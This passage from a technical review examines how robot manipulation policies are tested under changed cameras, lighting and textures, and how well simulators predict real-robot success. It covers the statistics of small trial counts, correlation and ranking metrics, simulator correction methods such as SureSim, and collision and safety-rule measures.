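Xie and colleagues tested two pairs of changes on the robot. The policy succeeded 52.8% of the time with a new table texture alone, 50.0% with the new texture and new distracting objects, and 55.6% with the new texture and a new background. They conclude that the effects of most pairs do not compound, and that researchers can therefore study each factor separately.

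The trials are too few to support that conclusion. If the changes act independently, the formula given earlier predicts

0.528 × 0.806 / 0.917 ≈ 46%

for a new texture with new distracting objects, and about 51% for a new texture with a new background. The robot beat each prediction by only one or two successes in 36 trials. The results therefore fit independent effects about as well as they fit no added effect at all.

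Fei and colleagues found in LIBERO-Plus that success under two combined changes was lower than it would be if each change affected success independently. The robot trials don't contradict this, because they never combined the camera change with any other, and the two added changes were mild.

### Moving real cameras in 2026

Policies newer than RT-1 also fail when a real camera moves. In the CamVLA experiments by Li, Jiang and colleagues, pi-0 and GR00T N1.7 succeeded about a quarter as often as usual after the camera was moved 15 degrees around the robot's base. Each policy's average at each angle covers 300 trials (20 attempts at each of five tasks from each of three cameras), so chance affects these results much less than those of the 2023 study.

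The geometry helps explain why the loss accelerates. If a policy doesn't compensate for a camera that has moved around the base by an angle θ, it reaches for a point turned by θ around the base. For an object at distance *d*, the miss is

2*d* sin(θ/2).

At half a metre, the error is about 4 cm for a 5-degree camera move, 9 cm for 10 degrees and 13 cm for 15 degrees. A gripper may still grasp an object after a 4 cm error, but not after a 13 cm one.

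Averages hide large differences between tasks. GR00T N1.7 set a basket upright in 95.0% of trials from the usual position, 88.3% at 5 degrees, 36.7% at 10 degrees and none at 15. It pushed a toy cabbage towards a pineapple in 65.0% of trials from the usual position, 53.3% at 5 degrees, 65.0% at 10 and 30.0% at 15. Testing only the pushing task would therefore miss the basket task's drop at 10 degrees. Pushing probably tolerates a larger error than grasping an edge does.

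The team limited camera shifts to 15 degrees because all the policies did badly beyond that. It calls this range typical of daily use, but cites no measurements of how far cameras move in working installations.

Huang and colleagues got matched training views in simulation by rendering the same moment twice. To get them on the real robot, they recorded each demonstration with several synchronised cameras. They then tested from a position that none of those cameras had occupied. The gain reported earlier is based on only ten trials per task and camera position.

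### Drift and expectation

Laboratory conditions change even when nobody intends it. Daylight moves across the table, motors warm up, and operators get better at placing objects. If a team tests policy A all morning and policy B all afternoon, any of these changes can look like a difference between the policies. An operator's expectations can also bias the result, for example if they give a favored policy an easier starting position or count a doubtful grasp as a success.

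Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, designed its trials to limit both problems. The evaluator runs every policy once on the same starting arrangement, in random order and without knowing which policy is which, before moving on to the next arrangement. A slow change in the light therefore affects all the policies about equally. After each run, the evaluator restores the objects by lining them up with a picture of the intended scene overlaid on the live camera image.

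Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them. That is accurate enough for most comparisons, though the disagreements could matter when two policies differ by only a few points.

This procedure is harder to apply to changed scenes. An evaluator may not know which policy is running, but will see that the table has a new cloth. Repapering a wall after every trial is also impractical, so testers are tempted to run all the trials in one condition together, which brings back the problem of drift. Returning to the unaltered scene at intervals would reveal drift with little extra work.

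#### What Toyota's team changed

The study compared single-task policies with Large Behavior Models (LBMs), which first train on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations. Each policy controlled two robot arms on a table. The team ran 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

The paper uses "distribution shift" for quite different things on hardware and in simulation.

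| | What changed |
|---|---|
| Real robot, new station | The same objects on a workstation absent from the training data for that task |
| Real robot, new objects | Unfamiliar versions of the objects to handle, with varying amounts of clutter |
| Simulation | Lighting, surroundings, scene camera, and the colours and textures of the objects and table, plus extra objects in one set of tasks |

The study contains no controlled hardware test of lighting, texture or camera angle. A new station probably differs slightly in all three, and in the arms, so a drop in performance there can't be attributed to any one of them.

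The choice of real conditions also limits what can be concluded from the results. In a footnote, the team says it tried many changes informally, then picked ones that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make most starting arrangements fail. This makes sense for comparing two training methods, since there is little to learn when both policies score zero. But the remaining drops are a poor guide to how much a changed scene can reduce performance.

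#### What pretraining changed

LBMs fine-tuned for a task did better overall than single-task policies in both ordinary and changed conditions. In simulation, their advantage was clearer in changed conditions, where the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better on 10 of 16 familiar tasks, compared with 3 of 16 in ordinary conditions.

The hardware results don't show the same pattern. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better in two of three comparisons in ordinary conditions and in two of five in changed ones. Five comparisons are too few to rule out the pattern on real robots, but the evidence that pretraining helps most in changed scenes comes mainly from simulation.

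Without fine-tuning, the pretrained LBM did worse than the single-task policies on the real robot, both in ordinary conditions and at a new station.

The team also found a programming error that had incorrectly scaled some of the pretraining data. Repeating all the hardware trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected model in simulation. The correction made little difference in ordinary conditions but improved performance under distribution shift. The published results may therefore slightly understate the benefit of pretraining.

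### Robots that run their own tests

A robot that resets its own scene can run far more trials. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built three stations that do this with WidowX arms, on tasks involving a drawer, a toy sink and a cloth. After each episode, a network classifies the camera image as success or failure. A second policy then undoes the task, for example by closing the drawer. If the reset fails repeatedly, the system messages a person.

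Setting up a new task takes about 1,000 labelled images, 50 to 100 demonstrations of the reset, and up to three hours of human work. In one 24-hour test, a station ran about 850 episodes, and a person had to intervene three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the test took about three minutes of human time, whereas running the same trials by hand would have taken 16 hours.

The automatic results closely matched human-run trials, with an average Pearson r of 0.942 and an MMRV of 0.015 for six policies and 50 trials per task. The team also ran the same policies in SimplerEnv on the four drawer and sink tasks. SimplerEnv's r against the human-run trials, calculated from the published counts, was 0.94 for opening the drawer, 0.85 for moving an eggplant to the sink, 0.27 for closing the drawer and 0.13 for moving the eggplant to a basket. The table shows some of the largest disagreements,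 as successes out of 50. Open pi-0 is an independent reproduction of pi-0, and SuSIE is a policy that first generates a picture of its next goal.

| Policy and task | Human-run | AutoEval | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, close drawer | 46 | 46 | 2 |
| SuSIE, close drawer | 13 | 18 | 41 |
| Open pi-0, eggplant to basket | 7 | 7 | 45 |
| Open pi-0, eggplant to sink | 47 | 47 | 6 |

The team built the simulated drawer scene itself, so a flaw in that scene could explain some of the errors. But the sink scene came with SimplerEnv, and there the simulated results for Open pi-0 were almost the reverse of those on the real robot. The simulated sink resembles the real one but isn't a copy, which may partly explain the mismatch.

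Zhou and colleagues also used AutoEval to measure drift directly, testing one policy nine times in a row on the same task with 50 trials each time. The first seven scores varied by no more than chance would explain. After about eight hours the scores began to fall, which the team attributes to overheating motors. The stations now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. In a test of changed scenes, a drop like that could easily be mistaken for the effect of whichever condition was tested last.

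AutoEval can't yet test changed scenes. Each station has a fixed lamp to keep the light constant, and Zhou and colleagues expect that controlled changes to the camera, lighting or table would take major engineering work. The scoring and reset networks also rely on camera images, so dim light could make them fail along with the policy. A switchable lamp might solve this by restoring normal light before the system scores the episode. Tests with a moved camera would probably need a second, fixed camera for scoring and resetting.

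### Pooling trials from many laboratories

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions use the same DROID robot set-up but choose any scene and task they like, instead of reproducing a standard scene. A central server assigns each evaluator two policies without naming the policies. The evaluator runs both from nearly the same starting arrangement, scores each one's progress from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why.

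To turn these preferences into a ranking, a standard method gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB)).

A policy one unit stronger than its rival should win about 73% of the time. The formula does not include the task, although a task too hard for both policies reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore add terms for how hard different groups of tasks are and for how well each policy suits them. The software infers the groups from the preferences alone.

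The RoboArena team collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task in each comparison, for a total of 4,284 episodes. RoboArena's ranking matched the results of this full test better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks did. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because its ranking and the full test used the same scenes and tasks, while the conventional evaluation used different ones.

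RoboArena covers a much wider range of rooms than a single laboratory can, and its blind comparisons make favouritism difficult. But Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, such as the camera angle. A dim scene in one building may also have a different table, different objects and a harder task than a bright scene in another. Because both policies in a comparison face the same scene, the results could show which does better in dim scenes, but not how much the dimness reduces success.

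RoboColosseum, a newer project, is meant to offer much more robot time. It is separate from RoboColiseum, the simulated contest described earlier. According to O’Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, RoboColosseum involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and will provide more than 100 robots, 140 environments and 10,000 hours of testing. The partners intend to publish every episode, including the failures, which would let other researchers check the scoring and see whether a policy missed the object, dropped it or never moved.

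Ten thousand hours would be enough to test about 120 policies on the earlier grid of ten lights and ten camera angles, if resetting the scenes took no time. Whether the project helps answer questions about lighting or cameras depends on how the partners use those hours. If the 140 environments simply differ from one another, their results will have the same limitation as RoboArena's.

### Where hardware and simulation agree

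The tests agree most clearly about the effect of moving the camera. Turning the robot's head lowered the success of Xie and colleagues' policy by 46 points, and moving the camera 15 degrees lowered pi-0's by 47 points and GR00T N1.7's by 50. Results were similar in simulation, where the same 15-degree move cut pi-0's success from 65.3% to 6.3% after Li, Jiang and colleagues trained it on a single view. On the physical robot, pi-0's success fell slightly less, perhaps because it had trained on five views, although the tasks were also different.

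None of the policies in these hardware tests used a wrist camera. In LIBERO-RIG, pi-0 had one and still averaged 57.5% when the scene camera moved by 5 to 50 degrees. The hardware results therefore apply to robots that depend on a single outside or head-mounted camera, and probably overstate the loss for a robot that also has a wrist camera.

Simulated and real tests agree less on milder changes. Xie and colleagues built a simulated counterpart to their robot tests, called Factor World, and trained separate policies in it. New table textures and camera positions were again harder than new lighting or distracting objects. But new backgrounds, the easiest change on the real robot, were harder than the latter two in simulation. The team attributes this to the real training data, which already contained many different backgrounds. If so, the difference comes from what the policies were trained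 on and not from a fault in the simulator. This explanation also fits the small effect of camera changes in REALM.

Most of the hardware evidence suggests that lighting has a small effect. Xie and colleagues' policy lost about 8 points under new lamps, and in the June 2026 comparison of three simulators, visual changes were also the least damaging type of change on the real robot. The LIBERO-Plus results also show a small lighting effect for pi-0.5, but not for the older OpenVLA.

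Table texture is the visual factor whose effect is least settled. Patterned paper under the objects hurt the policy on the physical robot far more than new textures hurt RT-1 in SimplerEnv's rendered scenes. Pi-0.5 performs well with new background textures in LIBERO-Plus, but those simulated textures lack the creases and shine of real paper. Repeating the patterned-paper test with a current policy would take little equipment and would show whether newer policies have overcome this weakness or simulated textures are too easy.

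## Statistical limits on predicting real success

Even a success rate measured on a real robot is an estimate, because it comes from a limited number of episodes. In the original SimplerEnv comparison, the RT-1 (15%) checkpoint picked up the can in 69 of 75 real episodes, or 92%. Another 75 episodes would probably have given a somewhat different rate.

A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how different. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for sets of only ten trials, has the endpoints

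[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured success rate, *n* the number of episodes and *z* = 1.96. For 69 successes in 75 episodes, it runs from 83.6% to 96.3%. RT-1 (Converged) had 64 successes, which gives 75.6% to 91.6%. A simple interval for the difference between the two runs from −3 to +17 percentage points, so either checkpoint could be the better one.

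Smaller samples give much less precise estimates. Eight successes in ten episodes are compatible with a true success rate from 49% to 94%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences of less than 10 percentage points between policies, but that is optimistic. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 episodes per policy, for a test that would detect the difference 80% of the time.

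Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which establishing a gap took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 with a continuous progress score. As with REALM's scores, though, the conclusion is then about progress rather than completed tasks.

A run without failures also leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives an upper 95% bound of about

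*q* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Twenty perfect episodes therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 15%, and 300 for about 1%. Getting down to 0.1% takes 3,000 episodes without a single failure, or 50 hours of robot time at a minute each. A simulator can run 3,000 episodes before lunch, but the bound then applies to failures in the simulator.

### Five hundred episodes on ten tasks

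These formulas assume the episodes are independent. In LIBERO-RIG, each condition has 500 episodes, with 50 attempts at each of ten tasks. If a policy can't open a particular drawer, it will probably fail most of the 50 attempts at that task, so the last 40 add little information beyond the first ten.

A standard formula converts such data into an equivalent number of independent episodes:

*n*eff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*c*],

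where *m* is the number of episodes per task and *c* the correlation between two episodes on the same task. With *m* = 50 and *c* = 0.2, the 500 episodes are worth about 46. Running 5,000 episodes on the same ten tasks raises that only to 50. Adding tasks helps far more than adding repetitions.

This matters for predicting how the policy will do on new tasks. For these ten tasks alone, 500 episodes give a fairly precise estimate of its performance.

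Cui and colleagues pooled 168,000 episodes from eight policies at the middle severity level. Treating every episode as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9% for average success. Treating each task as the independent unit gives 74.2% to 78.9%, which is about twelve times as wide and about as precise as an interval from roughly 1,200 independent episodes. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because each of the four groups has only ten tasks to resample.

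The same problem affects leaderboards. Cui and colleagues randomly redrew the tasks in each group 5,000 times and ranked the policies after each draw. At the middle severity level, pi-0.5 ranked first in at least 99% of the draws in three groups, but in only 65% for LIBERO's longest tasks. On those tasks, five other policies were statistically indistinguishable from it.

Some published intervals leave out the variation between tasks. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools outcomes across tasks and explains that its intervals reflect the number of episodes, not this variation. Readers who miss that explanation could easily assume that a narrow interval also holds for new tasks.

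Trials are also clustered by lighting, tablecloth and camera position. Testing two new table textures 250 times each still samples only two textures, and SimplerEnv's rendered scenes have at most two variants of each feature. Real trials can be clustered by a shared operator, set-up or overheating motor.

### Correlations over a handful of policies

Three policies can finish in six different orders, so a simulator that ordered them at random would be right one time in six. Five policies can finish in 120 orders, 14 of which have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order, so a random ordering reaches that level about 12% of the time.

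In the three-simulator study described earlier, SimplerEnv's Spearman correlation under visual changes was 0.7 over five policies. That result alone is weak evidence that the simulator can rank policies. The study as a whole provides stronger evidence, because five of its eleven rankings reached 0.7, while chance alone would produce about one. But all eleven rankings use the same five policies, so a quirk in one policy can affect several results.

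Pearson *r* is just as uncertain. With five policies, a measured *r* of 0.9 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

The choice of policies also has a strong effect on *r*, as this invented example shows.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 71% |
| B | 84% | 67% |
| C | 88% | 73% |
| D | 92% | 69% |
| E | 10% | 5% |

For policies A to D, *r* is exactly 0, so the simulator does not help choose among them. Adding policy E raises *r* to 0.99, but E is bad enough to identify without a simulator.

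If the simulator's errors are unrelated to how good the policies are, *r* is approximately

*r* ≈ σR / √(σR² + σE²),

where σR is the spread of the policies' real success rates and σE is the typical size of the simulator's errors, both as standard deviations. With errors of 8 points, a set of policies with a spread of 30 points gives an *r* of 0.97, and a set with a spread of 4 points gives 0.45. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases.

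Li and colleagues' results on SimplerEnv's can task follow the same pattern. The correlation *r* falls from 0.976 for all six policies to 0.95 without the weakest, 0.62 without the two weakest and −0.94 for the top three.

A high correlation can also come from differences between tasks, as in the X2Real comparison. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates *r* over 16 method-task pairs, so it may have the same problem. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) constructs two simulators, each with an *r* of about 0.954 over three policies and three tasks. One ranks the best policy first on two of the tasks, and the other on none.

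Viola also calculates the worst loss that a published correlation allows, meaning how far the chosen policy's real success could fall below the best policy's. None of 51 correlations from robot-evaluation papers guarantees that the chosen policy is within five points of the best on each task. The highest, 0.995, still allows a loss of 14.4 points. A typical simulator with random errors would do much better than these worst cases, but a correlation alone can't show that a simulator is typical.

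Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each ranking mistake by the gap in real success between the misranked policies, gives a more useful guarantee. If *K* policies are compared and one scores highest in the simulator on each task, choosing that policy loses at most *K*/2 × MMRV in real success, averaged over tasks. On SimplerEnv's can task, this limit is 3 × 0.031, or 9.3 percentage points, and the actual loss was 6.7.

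All these guarantees treat the real success rates as exact. When Viola allowed each rate in four sets of real-robot results to lie anywhere in its 95% interval, even a perfect simulator could not guarantee a choice within five points. More simulated episodes would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the real trials.

Real success is even harder to predict for a policy that was not in the comparison. Viola shows that, even if the new policy comes from the same population as the tested ones, a 95% bound on the loss can always be informative only if the comparison had at least 19 policies. The robot comparisons in Viola's collection have at most eight.

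### Ranking, drops and individual failures

A simulator can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at another, so each kind needs its own paired data.

| Question | Real and simulated data needed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does the simulator rank policies correctly? | Several policies in the same condition | Their order, and the real size of any mistakes |
| Does it predict the size of a drop? | The same policy with and without the change | The two drops in success |
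| Does it predict which episodes fail? | Single episodes from matching starting arrangements | Success or failure, pair by pair |

Most of the published evidence answers the first question. The fine-tuning experiments in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* showed that a good answer to it doesn't settle the second.

Drops are expensive to check because they combine the errors of two success rates. Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 real episodes in normal light and 40 of 50 in dim light. The measured drop is 10 points, with a standard error of

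√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.071,

so its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. A simulator that predicted no drop would be consistent with these data, and so would one that predicted a drop of 20. Using the same starting arrangements in both lights can narrow the interval, since an arrangement that is hard in one light is usually hard in the other.

Predicting individual failures is a much stricter test than matching the overall success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80 of 100 starting arrangements in reality and on 80 in simulation, so the success rates match. If the simulated failures are unrelated to the real ones, the outcomes will still differ on about 32 arrangements, and only about four of the 20 real failures will also be failures in simulation. A developer studying the simulated failures would mostly be looking at arrangements where the policy succeeds in reality.

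Even an excellent simulator can't correctly predict the outcome of every episode, because a real robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from what looks like the same starting state.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Agreement between simulation and reality on individual episodes lets a small number of real trials correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SureSim.

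The tester draws scenes at random from the range of conditions of interest and runs the policy in simulated copies of all of them. For a random subset of *n* scenes, the tester also runs the policy on the real robot. Let *Y* be the real score in a scene, *f* the simulated score in its copy, and *N* the number of scenes with only a simulated score. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

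(1/*N*) Σ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

The first term covers the simulation-only scenes and the second covers the pairs. Suppose the simulator's long-run average is *F* and the true real success rate is *R*. On average, the first term equals *F* and the second equals *R* − *F*, so their sum is *R*. The simulator's bias cancels out, however large it is, but an inaccurate simulator still makes the estimate less precise.

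In an invented example, a policy is tested in 60 scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and in 1,000 other scenes in simulation only. In the paired scenes, it succeeds 51 times on the robot (85%) and 45 times in simulation (75%), so the correction is +10 points. It succeeds in 72% of the other scenes, which makes the corrected estimate 82%. This is lower than the 85% measured on the robot because the 60 paired scenes are slightly easier than average, at least in simulation.

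Whether this is better than using the real trials alone depends on the individual pairs. The table shows two ways to reach the same totals.

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 45 | 43 |
| Only the robot succeeds | 6 | 8 |
| Only the simulator succeeds | 0 | 2 |
| Both fail | 9 | 7 |
| Correlation between paired outcomes | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Standard error of corrected estimate | 4.1 points | 5.3 points |

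The 60 real episodes alone give a standard error of 4.6 points. Adding Simulator 1 lowers the standard error to what 75 real episodes would give without simulation, so it saves 20% of the real episodes. Adding Simulator 2 raises the standard error, because the differences between paired real and simulated outcomes vary more than the real outcomes do.

Giving the simulator less weight fixes this. The estimate becomes the real average plus λ times the difference between the simulator's average on the extra scenes and its average on the paired scenes. The formula above uses λ = 1. With plentiful simulation and the best λ, the share of real trials saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes. Simulator 2 would then save about a quarter of the real trials.

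#### What the robot experiments saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and up to 2,100 more in simulation. One was a small policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was pi-0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. Scores included partial credit, such as for grasping an object without placing it. To get an interval as narrow as the one from real trials alone, SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials for the first policy and over 20% fewer for pi-0.

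By the ρ² rule, savings of 20% to 25% would imply a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5, but the measured correlations were 0.70 and 0.59. The gap probably comes mostly from SureSim's intervals, which are wider because they are valid for small samples without assuming normally distributed errors. SureSim also fixes the simulator's weight at 1, but that is not the main reason for the gap, since the variances in the paper suggest possible savings of about 48% and 35% even with that weight. Badithela and colleagues also tried estimating the best weight from the pairs, but in some tests on artificial data the resulting intervals missed the true value too often.

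The correlations also use averaged results rather than single matched episodes. For each real pi-0 trial, the team averaged 20 simulated trials with slightly different object positions. For the tomato policy, it also averaged five real attempts per object. Averaging reduces random variation, so correlations between single episodes would probably be lower.

In another test of pi-0, the simulator didn't help at all. When the team left out the hardest of four starting positions, the average real score rose to 98.3% and the correlation fell to −0.05. With almost no failures, there was little variation to predict, much as *r* drops sharply when only strong policies are compared. The method therefore helps least when a policy is already very reliable.

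#### When to redo the correction

The correction applies to one policy, one simulator and one range of scenes. The tester needs new pairs after retraining the policy, changing the renderer or physics, switching to another robot, or adding conditions the original scenes did not cover. Pairs collected in normal light can't correct a prediction for dim light, because the simulator may underestimate real success in one and overestimate it in the other.

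A tester with ten lighting conditions and ten camera angles can correct the simulator's average success rate over all hundred combinations by pairing simulated and real trials in randomly chosen combinations. This isn't enough to correct the result for any single combination.

The extra simulated scenes must also come from the same population as the paired ones, which is difficult in practice. In the main pi-0 experiment, the average simulated score was 82.0% on copies of the real objects and 77.2% on the extra objects from a digital library. The corrected estimate is therefore about 78%, although the real robot scored 82.5%. This estimate is reasonable if the library represents the objects the robot will meet, but about five points too low if the real collection does. No statistical method can determine which population is right. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction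 to fine manipulation with scanned scenes, and must also assume that its paired and simulated scenes come from the same distribution.

### Choosing policies with the simulator

A simulator's scores become less reliable once developers use them to choose or tune policies. Suppose ten checkpoints differ in real success with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the simulator favours or penalises each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 6. The best simulated score will be about 10 points above the average, but only

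3² / (3² + 6²) = 20%

of that lead, or 2 points, will be real on average. The rest comes from picking the checkpoint that happened to suit the simulator. More simulated episodes would measure the misleading lead more precisely without making it any more real.

The same simulator's results could correlate strongly with real success rates across a varied set of policies. If those real rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, *r* would be about 0.96, compared with about 0.45 among the ten checkpoints.

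Repeated tuning makes this worse, because each round keeps whatever raised the simulated score, including adaptations to the simulator's textures or physics that don't help on a real robot. Training on a benchmark's own perturbations can have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues remark that OFT-Plus would have appeared robust on a benchmark with only camera changes, although it gained almost nothing under other kinds of changes. Keeping some scenes or a second simulator out of tuning helps detect this, as long as they are never used for tuning later.

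A safer approach is to shortlist policies in simulation and choose among them with real trials. For SimplerEnv's Google Robot tasks, Viola estimates that testing only the top three of six policies would save 41% of the real trials, with a 95% probability that the final choice is within five points of the best. The estimate assumes that the published success rates are exact. For Zhou and colleagues' later comparison of SimplerEnv with their automated robot stations, the estimated saving is zero.

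## What robustness scores can and cannot show about safety

A success rate counts all failures alike. A gripper that closes on air beside a can fails the trial, and so does one that breaks itself by hitting the table too hard, though only the second does any harm.

In the original SimplerEnv comparison, Li and colleagues planned 54 real drawer episodes for each policy, but the operators stopped testing RT-1 (Begin), the barely trained checkpoint, after two because they thought it could damage the robot. In simulation the policy ran all its episodes and scored 13.9%, the average of 27.8% at closing drawers and zero at opening them. Closing a drawer takes little more than a push in the right direction, so some of those successes may have come from the kind of movement that alarmed the operators. The published simulation results contain only success rates, with no measure of how hard the arm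 hit the cabinet.

The same policy can also cause different amounts of harm. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, trained a picking policy in a simulator that treats every part as rigid. On the real robot, the policy worked with either a rigid gripper or a compliant one, which gives way on contact. The table below shows the results when the real work surface was 6 mm higher than expected.

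| | Rigid gripper | Compliant gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the object | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| Safety stop | 53.3% | 16.7% |

If no episode counted as both a lift and a stop, safety stops made up 84% of the rigid gripper's failures and 45% of the compliant one's. The rigid simulator would give both grippers the same robustness score, although one triggered three times as many stops. Six millimetres is also a small error. If the policy did not compensate, a camera one metre away would misplace a point by that much after turning a third of a degree.

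### Unsafe successes and idle robots

*MANIGUARD* checks every simulated step of 200 household tasks against written rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it. Among policies fine-tuned on its demonstrations, 6% to 21% of successful episodes broke a rule. Pi-0 and pi-0.5 had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but pi-0 broke rules in 23.8% of its episodes and pi-0.5 in 17.5%.

A low rate of broken rules can be misleading too. Policies without the fine-tuning kept the rules in 78% to 83% of episodes, but in at least half of those the robot never touched any of the objects in the task. The benchmark therefore splits the violation rate into two factors:

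violation rate = share of episodes with contact × violation rate in those episodes.

For pi-0.5, the overall violation rate was 41% × 54% ≈ 22% before fine-tuning and 84% × 21% ≈ 18% after it. Fine-tuning made violations much less likely in trials where the policy started working, but the policy started working in twice as many trials, so the overall rate barely changed. Changing the scene can reduce how often the policy starts working. If dim light leaves the arm hovering above the table, the overall violation rate drops and the policy looks safer because it is doing less.

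Robustness scores are still somewhat relevant to safety, because failed episodes tend to be more dangerous than successful ones. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that robots broke safety rules far more often in failed episodes. In *SafeManip* (2026), the risk of breaking a rule at each opportunity was 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed episodes as in successful ones. A change that lowers the success rate therefore probably raises the risk of harm, but this range is too wide to calculate the added risk from the drop in success.

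### Collisions and rough movement in changed scenes

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) points out that studies of lighting and viewpoint usually measure how much task success drops, but not the physical consequences of the failures. Several studies from 2026 measure these consequences directly.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on a simulated two-armed robot in furnished rooms. It counted a collision if the robot moved an object unrelated to the task by more than 1 cm or tilted it by more than about 6 degrees, or if the robot kept pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. The table gives success and collision rates, in percent, from tests without visual changes.

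| Policy | Success, clear scene | Collisions, clear scene | Success, cluttered scene | Collisions, cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 70 | 12 | 61 | 32 |
| pi-0 | 60 | 15 | 47 | 45 |
| X-VLA | 50 | 9 | 40 | 39 |

Clutter roughly tripled or quadrupled the collision rate, and adding six objects caused most of the increase. About a fifth of pi-0.5's successes in cluttered scenes included a collision, so its success rate falls from 61% to 48% if only collision-free successes count.

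Visual changes had much less effect. On a subset of 12 tasks, the team changed the lighting, blurred the image slightly or shifted it by up to five pixels per frame. Pi-0.5's collision rate stayed at 24%, pi-0's rose from 27% to 28%, and X-VLA's rose from 26% to 30%. These changes were mild and none of them moved the camera, so the result is reassuring about ordinary changes in lighting but can't be extended to a camera that has been knocked out of position.

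Moving the camera can make a robot's movements rougher even when it completes the task. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, in successful LIBERO episodes. On one group of tasks, camera changes raised jerk by a median of 24.1% for pi-0.5 and 35.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. Pi-0.5's success rate was often close to that of another policy, VLANeXt, but its movements deteriorated much more. Higher jerk isn't harmful in itself, but it could matter when a robot is handling a full cup or a fragile part.

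Training for robustness can make a robot less safe. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested policies with a camera image that went black or stopped updating, and recorded unintended contact, disturbed objects and drops. Training on blacked-out images restored success in some conditions but increased unintended contact or disturbance in others. One plausible reason is that a robot that used to hesitate when the camera image failed now keeps moving. A developer who looked only at success would have counted this training as an improvement.

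### A thousand picks a day

The harm a robot does also depends on how often it meets each condition. Over *N* picks, the expected number of harmful ones is

*N* × Σ *p*c [*s*c *a*c + (1 − *s*c) *b*c],

where the sum runs over the conditions *c*. *p*c is the share of picks made in that condition, *s*c the success rate, *a*c the chance that a successful pick does harm, and *b*c the chance that a failed one does. A robustness benchmark measures only *s*c. The shares have to come from the workplace, and the chances of harm from tests that record contact and damage.

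Failure counts alone show why exposure matters. In LIBERO-RIG, Cui and colleagues measured 96.9% success for pi-0.5 in the nominal condition and 74.2% with the scene camera moved. At those rates, a robot making 1,000 picks a day would fail about 31 times a day in the nominal condition and 258 times with the camera moved. The rates are only illustrative, since they come from simulated tabletop tasks and the second averages five sizes of camera move.

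| Camera | Calculation | Expected failures in a day |
|---|---|---|
| In place all day | 1,000 × 0.031 | 31 |
| Displaced for 20 picks | 980 × 0.031 + 20 × 0.258 | 36 |
| Displaced all day | 1,000 × 0.258 | 258 |

Twenty picks with a displaced camera add only five failures, which staff might not notice. But a knocked camera usually stays displaced until somebody finds it. Suppose this happens on one day in 50 and lasts the whole day. The camera is still displaced for 2% of all picks, and the long-run average is still about 36 failures a day, but 49 of the 50 days have about 31 failures each and the other has 258.

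The failures happen together because they have the same cause, which creates risks that the average doesn't show. Someone who can calmly clear 31 failed picks a day may start rushing and reaching into the robot's workspace when there are 258.

Clustering also makes the problem easier to detect. Suppose the robot halts after three failures in a row and failures are otherwise independent. With the camera in place, it would halt by mistake about once in 35,000 picks, or once every five weeks. With the camera displaced, it would halt after about 77 picks on average, having failed about 20 times instead of 258. The rule can't prevent harm from the first failure, so it can't be the only protection.

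### What an average score leaves out

#### Rare combinations

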